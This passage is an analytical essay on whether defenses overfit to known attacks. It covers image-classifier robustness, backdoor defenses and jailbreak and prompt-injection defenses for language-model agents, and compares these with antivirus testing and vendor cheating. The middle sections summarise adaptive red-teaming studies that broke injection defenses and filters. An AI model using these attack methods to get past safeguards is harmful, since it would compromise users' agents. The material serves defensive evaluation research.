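In all four cases, the defense showed a gain under AutoAttack and a loss under a different attack. The losses may not mean much, because the original classifiers may not have been attacked as hard, but the gains did not hold up. If RobustBench ranked by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead both tables and the Stable Neural ODE defense would be fifth on CIFAR-10 instead of sixteenth.

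The "best known" column works well where somebody has tried to find a stronger attack. For the other 82 defenses the two columns match, which may only mean that nobody has found, or looked for, one.

### A family of defenses that AutoAttack misjudges

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found a larger error in defenses that use dummy classes. On CIFAR-10, these defenses add a dummy label for each of the ten real labels. They train the classifier to put altered pictures of trucks, for example, under "dummy truck", which it then reports as "truck". AutoAttack alters a picture to move it away from the real truck label. The picture most easily ends up under the dummy label, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

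Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes the image away from both labels. For one of these defenses, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under the new attack. Accuracy for two variants fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. RobustBench doesn't list the first defense, but on the April 2026 table it would have ranked 37th with 58.61% and 93rd with 29.52%. The design doesn't obviously fall under any of RobustBench's three exclusions.

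Yu and colleagues describe these defenses as strategically exploiting a flaw in the standard attacks. That may be unfair to the developers, whose stated aim was to ease the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images. Dummy labels are a natural way to attempt that, and developers can overfit a defense to a test unintentionally.

### Backdoor defenses and their familiar attacks

Defenses against backdoors are also often tested on old attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, far more than the "almost never" in the review's introduction. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dated from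 2021. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits, compared with about 20% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

The reviewers then ran 16 defenses against five attacks themselves. On CIFAR-100, two of the defenses cut the success rate of simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. A stealthier attack, which leaves the training images correctly labeled, was much harder to stop without ruining the classifier. On ImageNet, only one defense both stopped the attacks and kept the classifier useful.

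This fits the idea that defenses overfit to familiar attacks and easy images, but it isn't a clean test because ImageNet is also a harder dataset. Overfitting to known attacks also can't explain why one defense failed against BadNets, one of the oldest and most widely used attacks, which succeeded 93.8% of the time.

### Why reused pictures do less damage than reused attacks

Public leaderboards in ordinary machine learning have led to less overfitting than feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose original test pictures researchers had reused for years. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but classifiers that did better on the old pictures also did better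 on the new ones, by an even wider margin. If the high scores had come from tuning to the old pictures, those improvements should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new pictures were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. Contestants could submit repeatedly and see a public ranking throughout, but the organizers determined the winner using separate data that they used only once. Comparing the two rankings, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

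This result may not hold when there is an adversary. The final data in a Kaggle contest come from the same source no matter what the contestants submit. An attacker picks the inputs that a particular defense handles worst, so a good average on familiar inputs doesn't predict how the defense will handle the attacker's inputs. Because each change to a defense requires a new attack, Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to test data.

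If this explanation is right, robust accuracy should carry over to new pictures under the same attack, but often not to new attacks, even on the same pictures. The first prediction holds up. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several variations of CIFAR-10, including a set of newly collected pictures, and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on the variations and on the original.

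Some image-classifier defenses overfit severely to known attacks, but others don't. New attacks ruined most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, halved the score of the leading dummy-class defense and wiped out the gains from MeanSparse. But they barely changed the scores of plain adversarially trained classifiers. The defenses most at risk seem to be those that get their advantage from interfering with the attacker's search. The comparison isn't perfect, because RobustBench screens out many suspect designs, while the researchers who broke defenses often chose defenses that illustrated a particular weakness.

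## Whether language-model defenses overfit to known attacks

Developers of language-model defenses have mostly tested them on fixed lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and many have reported attack success rates close to zero. When other researchers adapt their attacks to the same defenses, the rates are usually far higher. Overfitting explains part of the rise, but the new attacks are also stronger against any system, defended or not, and some published scores were wrong.

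Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a public test of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The agent works on a user's task in a simulated office, chat, travel or banking system and comes across an instruction hidden there by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

### Twelve defenses and a stronger attacker

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues released the results of attacking twelve defenses, in a paper that USENIX Security, a leading security conference, accepted for 2026. The defenses belong to four families:

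- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- Training defenses teach the model itself to resist, using examples of attacks. They are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. They are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
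- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

All the attacks repeated the same steps: propose an input, see how the defended system responds, and revise the most promising attempts. A program usually carried out these steps, but in a contest people did. For each defense, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

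MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The attacks on RPO succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, and those on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded every time. More than 90% of attacks got past three of the four filters, and 71% got past the fourth, PIGuard. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

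The contest drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed in one attack at a time and watched what the agent did. They beat every challenge. The researchers also gave 29 of the challenges to an automated search, which beat 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because a challenge counted as beaten if anybody beat it, while the search had one run at each. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one beat 75% and the other two beat fewer than the search did. In a separate contest that the company Gray Swan hosted, more than 400 people attacked 13 models and broke each one at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

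Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons. Small, fixed tests are misleading because developers design their defenses around known attacks, while real attackers use others. Automated attacks are useful, but a defense that survives them may still be weak. Human attackers still find weaknesses that programs miss. Models used as judges make mistakes that an attacking program can learn to exploit. In one run against StruQ, for example, the program raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed little about the defense.

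### Comparing defended and undefended models

Models with no added defense also do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones, so the gap between the two scores doesn't by itself measure overfitting. AgentDojo's standard attack worked on plain Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time, and the automated search worked 100% of the time. There was no added defense that could have been overfit. The search was a better attack, and it could try up to 800 times per case.

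A fairer measure is how much protection the defense adds against each kind of attack:

benefit = success rate without the defense − success rate with it.

If a defense has overfitted, its benefit should be large against known attacks and small against new ones. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, fits that description. The training cut the success rate of the standard attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the search only from 100% to 96%.

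The other defenses are add-ons that work with any model. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 80 attack cases:

| Added defense | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
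| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON shows the same pattern as MetaSecAlign, with a benefit of 30 points against the standard attack and 11 against the search. PIGuard's benefit was 30 points against the standard attack and 29 against the search, so what it had learned carried over, but the agent completed barely half as many of its users' tasks with PIGuard as without it. Spotlighting and PromptGuard did little against either kind of attack, so they are weak but not overfitted to the standard one.

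The attack success rates in the standard test were badly misleading, but its ranking of the defenses held up fairly well. The two defenses that stopped every standard attack also did best against the search. A buyer who used the standard test to choose among these products would have chosen sensibly but greatly overestimated their security. With another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the test couldn't even help a buyer choose, because the standard attack failed every time, with or without a defense. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense.

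With 80 cases, a difference of a point or two in these comparisons means nothing. For Protect AI, the researchers left out some cases that the filter made impossible. The results can also hide a real benefit when an attack gets enough tries to succeed on every undefended case, because a defense can make each of those hundreds of tries much less likely to succeed and still be beaten eventually. Nasr and colleagues say they didn't set out to compare defenses with one another.

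### Tests by other researchers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had found a similar gap in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had one of the best records on AgentDojo and resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random selection of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated systems.

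CAISI used held-out tasks, so its 81% attack success rate can't come from tailoring an attack to each task. The result does show that the model's score on known attacks was a poor guide to the danger from new ones. It doesn't show whether Anthropic had overfitted the model to the known attacks. Testing that would involve running the new attacks on the older Sonnet as well. If they succeeded just as often there, the newer version had improved mostly against the known attacks.

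*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, another public set of prompt injections. It used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defense. With no defense, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one model and 9% on the other. Most defenses lowered those rates, in the best case from 56% to 12%. When the attacks were adapted to the defenses, every attack succeeded more than half the time.

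One of the eight was a detector from Protect AI, the company whose filter Nasr and colleagues also tested. It caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one model and 10% on the other. Zhan and colleagues used methods that need access to a model's internal calculations, so their results apply to an attacker who can obtain copies of both the model and the detector. That is realistic for an open model with a public detector, but not for most commercial services.

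*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) estimates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each of several defenses, it takes the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack, then averages each across the defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a version of Llama, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher, which makes the average gap across the two models 15.8 points. The real gap could well be smaller, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were chosen because they were vulnerable.

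The same paper tests overfitting more directly by training Qwen3-4B on both fixed attacks and new ones generated by an automated attacker. Most of the generated attacks were variations on two templates, because the attacker kept repeating what had worked. The success rate of one family of attacks left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper interprets this as a failure to generalize, but its averages show that the training did carry over, though unevenly. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and under an adaptive search it fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

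They then built a defense that trains on more varied attacks and checks each action against the user's original request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. This is a good result for the field, but with a set of 40 cases, each case changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Many earlier defenses also looked good until outsiders attacked them.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how attack success changes with the number of attempts. Three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took turns attacking and defending in 21 scenarios. Attackers had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. Across all 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Claude,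 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and still rising when the tests stopped.

No defender had tuned itself to the first round, so those numbers are not evidence of overfitting. Jain and colleagues had also revised their scenarios so that successes could emerge over several rounds, which probably helps explain the very low first-round rates. In a more informative control on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that memory won none of 36, although both had 15 tries. The attackers benefited from feedback, which a fixed list does not provide.

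The benchmark's overall ranking may also be of little use to a particular buyer, because the model that resists attacks better can differ by scenario. In larger follow-up tests of two scenarios, Claude gave away a secret password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a reviewer's approval of a paper, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and against Claude in none.

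### Filters that may have seen the test

A filter can overfit by training on the same data used to test it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used Protect AI detector got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on a newer set that it couldn't have trained on. F1 combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a score of zero means the detector caught no attacks.

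*GuardNet* treats the collapse as evidence of memorization, but there may be a simpler explanation. The newer set consists of plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, while the detector is designed to spot instructions injected into other text. It may therefore be working as intended when it ignores an openly harmful question.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of one IBM filter fell by only 6.5 points. If public rankings had led developers to tune their filters to well-known prompts, one would expect this sort of result, in which the leader fell furthest and a less celebrated filter held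 steady.

But the two sets differ in content as well as age. Young's totals are consistent with a public set of 1,300 prompts, 500 of them harmless, whereas only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of nearly 32 points without any overfitting. Most of the new harmful prompts were also worded as research or business requests, which may make them harder to recognize. Young suggests that some filters were trained on the public prompts, and that may be right, especially for a filter whose score fell by 57 points. Confirming it would require new prompts of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the public ones.

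### When the measurement is at fault

Scores can also be wrong when nobody has tuned anything. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with different judges. One judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrases. Another was a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language had the highest success rate under the phrase-matching judge (96.0%) and the lowest under the language model (2.7%). On one model, 31 of the 50 answers merely translated the request back into English.

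Changing the number of tries reversed another ranking. A method that rewrites the request led a method based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. The fiction-based method led by 66% to 16% after the researchers gave it five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one.

These reversals concern attacks, whereas a defense leaderboard ranks defenses. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the overall order of their three target models did not reverse, and that the same model was the weakest under every judge. Their results give reason to expect that a poor judge could reorder a table of defenses, for instance if one system tends to refuse in words that aren't on the list of phrases, but they don't show this happening.

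Repeated tries make a judge's false alarms matter more, because an attack usually counts as successful if even one answer is flagged as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent answers is about 64%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected several attacks' scores for these false alarms, and in one comparison the attack that had looked best became the worst. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

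Other testing errors make a defense look stronger than it is. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called WildGuard against attacks that disguise harmful requests by encoding them. Either the filter or the model behind it can refuse a request, and the paper counted these refusals separately. When the filter read the disguised requests, it blocked 28% to 30% of them and accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals. When the test program gave it the original requests instead, it blocked 98% and accounted for 99% of refusals, and the attack success rate dropped from between 25% and 48% to 1%.

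A filter in actual use would never see the original request, because the attacker sends only the encoded version. The test programs that Zhang, Guan and colleagues examined had no way to record the two versions separately, so even careful researchers could repeat the mistake. For another defense, correcting this mistake reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 points to 3. The 0% in the title comes from a third setting, in which the request arrived as a picture of text. A filter that reads only text never saw the request, so all the refusals came from the model. This result reflects a gap in what the filter covers, not overfitting or a mistake in the test.

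Even an adaptive score depends on which attack the tester used. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. A different automated attack succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The filter would look about six times as strong on a leaderboard that ran only the first attack as on one that ran only the second.

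### Attackers with fewer tries and less knowledge

Many real attackers don't know which defense they face and can't try hundreds of times without somebody noticing. So one could object that adaptive tests measure safety against attackers few users will ever face.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the limits of the attacker. They accept that a defense can work by requiring too much computation to break, as encryption does. But they distinguish computation beyond any existing technology from a day on a GPU cluster, which many people can afford.

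Their results also suggest that the attackers needed less than the objection supposes. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker needed one more query with Spotlighting than without it. Detailed knowledge of the defense helped but wasn't essential. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it. The contestants who beat every challenge didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

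In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a much tighter limit. Their attackers targeted agents that browse websites, had at most 10 rounds per page and couldn't see inside the defense. They succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent and defense. However, they knew the defense's rules and could read its explanations of its decisions, and an ordinary criminal may have neither advantage.

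An attacker can also develop attacks in one setting and use them in another. CAISI's red-teamers wrote their attacks on one set of tasks and used them on others. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are publicly available, so an attacker can practice on a private copy for as long as necessary. Reused attacks don't always work, though, especially on a different model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, the sequences worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model and 11.8% of the time on the other two.

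Some of the evidence supports the objection. The attackers in Jain's control who got no feedback never won. In Nasr's tests of filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service needn't reveal. And a defense that a persistent attacker can beat may still make a casual one give up. In one contest challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker of average skill would need about 250 tries per success instead of about 9. Spotlighting had no such effect, and on a smaller Gemini model, a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it.

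The reply is therefore convincing about whether these defenses are robust, but it doesn't address how much they protect a buyer against ordinary attackers. Nasr and colleagues concede part of this when they call filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A leaderboard could cover both by publishing attackers' success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries.

They also left out plan-then-execute designs, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material, so a hidden instruction arrives too late to change the plan. The researchers' attack would have been bound to fail against these designs in most of the scenarios, which is why they were excluded. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do. But because they weren't tested, the twelve failures don't show that every defense against prompt injection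 fails.

A badly run adaptive test is no better than none. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a training defense and tests its models against an existing automated attack. In most cases the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

### Telling the effect of a ranking from the effect of a weak test

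MetaSecAlign and MELON look overfitted to known attacks, but a public leaderboard may not be the cause. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses whose developers had chosen different benchmarks, and many of those developers wanted to report a low attack success rate in a research paper. A developer who trains on the available attacks and then tests on similar ones can overfit without a public leaderboard.

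To blame the ranking for overfitting, a researcher would have to show that it led developers to improve their defenses against the listed attacks but not against equally strong unlisted ones. A leaderboard operator could separate the effect of ranking from the effect of publication by collecting new attacks and dividing them at random into three groups. It would publish the first group and rank defenses on it, publish the second without ranking defenses on it, and keep the third secret.

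| Invented attack success rates | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Published and ranked | 40% | 5% |
| Published, not ranked | 40% | 20% |
| Secret | 40% | 30% |

In this example, 10 points of the improvement are general, because they appear even on attacks no developer saw. Publishing the attacks accounts for another 10 points, and ranking defenses on them accounts for the last 15. If all three rates had fallen to 10%, the ranking would have done no harm of this kind and might have done a lot of good. The random division matters because it makes the groups equally difficult at the start, unlike the old and new attacks in the studies above.

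The experiment could still miss some overfitting. Attacks from one collection resemble each other, so a defense tuned to the first group might also stop the third but fail against a different kind of attack. A final round with adaptive attackers would reveal that.

Weaker evidence would be easier to get. Researchers could test versions of a product released before and after a leaderboard opened, using both the listed attacks and similar unlisted ones. A sudden improvement on only the listed attacks would suggest overfitting, particularly if unranked products showed no such change. Training records would also help if they showed that a developer had added the listed attacks to its training data after seeing a poor rank.

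## What antivirus tests did to products and to malware writers

For well over a decade, testers judged antivirus products against a published list of viruses. Companies knew what was on the list, and their products had to detect all of it to earn an award. Nobody set aside a random secret group for comparison, so the record can't isolate the effect of ranking. But people who built and tested the products have described how the tests changed the products, and police and court records show how malware writers prepared their files.

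### The WildList and the VB100

Most antivirus programs of the 1990s were scanners, which recognized viruses that antivirus companies already knew about. By 1999 researchers knew of more than 43,000 viruses, but only a small share seemed to be infecting real users. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList in 1993 to record which ones were. Volunteer reporters, many from antivirus companies, sent in the viruses that customers had found. A virus joined the main list once two reporters had sent it in, and a supplementary list if only one had. Wells (1999) cautions in *The WildList* that the listed viruses are not necessarily the most common ones, and says that ICSA, Secure Computing and the magazine Virus Bulletin were using the list to test and certify products.

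Virus Bulletin's VB100 award required a product to detect every virus on the main list without raising a false alarm on clean files. The award was pass-or-fail, but the magazine also printed products' detection rates side by side, which readers could treat as a ranking.

Companies had access to the test set partly because they had supplied much of it. They also needed samples of spreading viruses to protect their customers, so keeping the samples secret would have made the test harder to game but left users less protected. Tuning scanners to this list also gave users some direct protection, because a scanner that recognizes a virus that copies itself unchanged can stop it on every computer it reaches. A jailbreak is harder to stop this way because the person using it can reword it at each attempt.

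### Criticism from inside the industry

Vesselin Bontchev, who worked for an Icelandic antivirus company and was one of the WildList's reporters, argued in *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999) that the list had become more important than its quality justified. Products had only two or three hundred viruses to detect, so most scored close to 100%, and buyers couldn't tell them apart. One major company had said publicly that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary.

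The rest were still dangerous, because anyone could download most of them from virus exchange sites. Someone at an American firm got a little-known Russian virus to test antivirus software and accidentally released it. It infected 3,500 workstations, and none of the firm's antivirus products detected it. Bontchev still wanted testers to use the list, but only to rule out products that missed viruses on it. He thought a product that caught them all still needed closer examination. Carlini and colleagues later said much the same about non-adaptive tests of image classifiers.

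User reports also distorted the list, because users mostly reported viruses that their software couldn't handle. Alan Solomon, who ran another antivirus company, once released a version of his software that deliberately failed to remove Cascade, a virus people thought might be extinct, and many reports of it followed. This bias at least pushed the list toward viruses that products were missing.

A second bias may have had the opposite effect. The ColdApe virus sent a taunting email to Virus Bulletin's editor as it spread, so the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites after about 15 weeks. According to the list's organizers, no other reporter had reported it, although many victims were customers of two large antivirus companies that had their own reporters. Bontchev suspected that some companies avoided reporting viruses their current products didn't detect. If so, those companies were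 helping to choose the viruses they were tested on and leaving out ones they would miss.

Bontchev also noticed that many virus writers now wanted their creations to "make it onto the WildList", which some of them saw as recognition. The public list influenced these attackers by offering them prestige rather than information about weak products. Bontchev doesn't say how many writers felt this way or whether they wrote more viruses because of it.

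By 2007 the list was also out of date. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) found that it usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered. Many testers then used a three-month-old edition, according to one report, to give companies time to add the samples. A virus could be five months old before anyone tested a product against it. Such a test measured whether a company had added the listed samples, but gave little evidence of whether its customers had been safe when the virus was new.

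The list was also growing slowly, by about 20 entries a month in early 2007, while AV-Test, the German laboratory where Marx and Dessmann worked, was receiving around 225,000 new malicious files a month. Many of those files were variants of the same few families, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. A more important limitation was that the list admitted only programs that spread by themselves. Trojan horses, which don't, made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 by one company's count. Only 11 of the 84 reporters named on the May 2007 list had reported anything.

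*AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reports that antivirus researchers and testers who met in Reykjavik that spring agreed almost unanimously that the list no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Someone from Microsoft said that companies clung to the list because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why, if so, some products failed in every review. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* suggests an answer. Passing usually took more than detecting the samples, and a product that detected them all could still fail a test such as the VB100 because of a single false alarm.

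### The case for a fixed bar

Virus Bulletin published a defense of the list the next month, *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007). Landesman concedes most of the complaints but argues that a clear, fixed standard had "consistently improved detection across the board". Companies had to work hard to meet it and had to earn enough trust for others to share samples with them. Landesman thought this was especially valuable when criminals were selling fake antivirus programs, because ordinary people needed a simple way to tell real products from fake ones.

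Landesman gives no detection figures. Virus Bulletin had reported in January 2000 that most major products were detecting viruses about equally well. One would expect that result if a fixed standard had led the weaker products to improve, but also if every vendor had learned to detect the same few hundred viruses, and scores on the list can't show which happened.

A retrospective test takes a product as it stood before a virus appeared, without later updates, and checks whether it would have caught the virus. AV-Test ran such a test on new WildList entries in the last quarter of 2007, and Panda Security's *2007 WildList Proactive Detection* reports that Panda's product caught 60 of 61. At least one product could therefore catch listed viruses that its maker hadn't yet seen. However, Panda was publicizing its own good result, and the test covered only the narrow kind of malware that the list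 accepted, which excluded the Trojan horses that made up most new malware.

A fixed test requirement can also remain in place after the threat has passed. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* criticizes certification tests for requiring companies to keep detecting old Windows 95 viruses, although hardly any major product was seeking certification for a system on which those viruses could run.

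In 2010 Harley and Lee reported that some companies had withdrawn from tests that relied heavily on the list. One objection was that participants could get the test set. By then, most mainstream testers had added or switched to dynamic tests, in which the malware runs while the product tries to stop it.

### How companies tuned their products

The most detailed accounts of tuning products to the tests come from people at antivirus companies. They had a motive to blame the testers, but they also describe conduct that embarrasses their own industry.

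Košinár, Malcho and colleagues, in *AV Testing Exposed* (2010), wrote from the antivirus company ESET. They explain how a test can reward a product for being wrong. Testers' collections often contained junk, such as damaged files that couldn't run or programs that were harmless. Let *R* be the share of real malware that a product detects, *J* the share of junk it flags, and *B* the share of junk in the test. Then

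measured rate = *R* × (1 − *B*) + *J* × *B*.

Suppose one product detects 99% of real malware and flags 10% of junk files, while another detects 95% and flags 80%. If 8% of the files in a test are junk, the first scores 91.88% and the second 93.80%. The worse product scores higher whenever junk makes up more than about 5.4% of the files, and Košinár and colleagues say that unsuitable files often made up 10% or more. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, recalls companies that flagged junk files they knew to be harmless because they feared a bad result in a poor but influential test.

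Even a clean collection may be too small to rank products with similar detection rates. Košinár and colleagues simulated a million malicious files and two products that detected slightly different shares of them. They then drew random samples of the files and counted how often a sample failed to rank the products correctly.

| Files in the sample | Wrong order, 97.0% against 96.9% | Wrong order, 97.0% against 96.8% |
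|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 36.3% | 22.9% |
| 100,000 | 8.2% | 0.6% |

With 1,000 files, the first comparison is little better than a coin toss. They estimate that reliably separating those two products takes about 320,000 files. A company that reacted to gaining or losing a place in a smaller test could easily have been reacting to chance.

Counting every file equally also gives widespread threats too little weight. Sasser was a worm that spread across the internet in 2004. If it were one file in a test of 10,000, a product that missed it would lose only 0.01 percentage points, even though its users would have been unprotected against one of the main threats of the day.

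Corrons and Zwienenberg, who worked for the antivirus companies Panda and ESET, describe in *Anti-malware testing undercover* (2016) how years of such tests affected products. Some testers still had products scan millions of inactive malicious files on a hard drive, so companies spent staff time adding crude signatures for files that no user was likely to meet. Some tested protection against software exploits only with the standard attacks in Metasploit, a public toolkit. A company could easily write detections for those attacks and get an excellent score with a product that would fail against any others.

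Speed tests forced companies to fix products that badly slowed computers, which users wanted. But once a product scanned only where it needed to, the easiest way to make it faster was to scan less than it should. Some products stopped scanning altogether when they detected an installer running, because testers timed installations. Several well-known companies chose default settings that would score well, then advised users to change them for better protection.

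Some laboratories name each malicious file by its hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. Corrons and Zwienenberg report that a few products detected malware under such a name but missed the same file under an ordinary one, so detection depended on a sign of the test rather than on the malware itself.

Corrons and Zwienenberg also describe a test that they say clearly improved security. Some years earlier, a researcher had found that badly formed emails could slip malware past scanners. The researcher and a tester warned every company and gave them time to fix the flaw before running the test. As with the WildList, the companies knew exactly what the test would contain. But fixing the flaw required changing how a scanner read email, so preparing for the test also protected users.

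### Settings that users did not have

In 2015 three leading laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew the year's awards from Qihoo 360, a Chinese company. Qihoo's product could use several detection engines, including its own and one licensed from its rival Bitdefender. The laboratories' *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* states that the products submitted for testing behaved significantly differently from those that users had. The tested versions had the Bitdefender engine on and Qihoo's own off, while the users' versions had the reverse. The laboratories said the users' settings would give "a considerably lower level of protection", according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

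Users could turn on the other engines, but the testers found that most kept the default settings, according to BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015). Qihoo denied sending the laboratories a different version and said it would leave their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of similar practices. The laboratories examined both companies' products and found flags marked with the names of test laboratories. Tencent also lost rankings, according to the headline of CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating*.

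The scores may have been accurate for the settings that the laboratories tested, but few customers were using those settings. This problem differs from overfitting, and a secret or constantly changing list of attacks wouldn't have prevented it. The remedy is for testers to obtain the product the way customers do, though even that might not have been enough here. According to the labs' statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, the test settings also appeared in versions on "ostensibly public sections" of Qihoo's websites.

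### Fresh samples and home-made viruses

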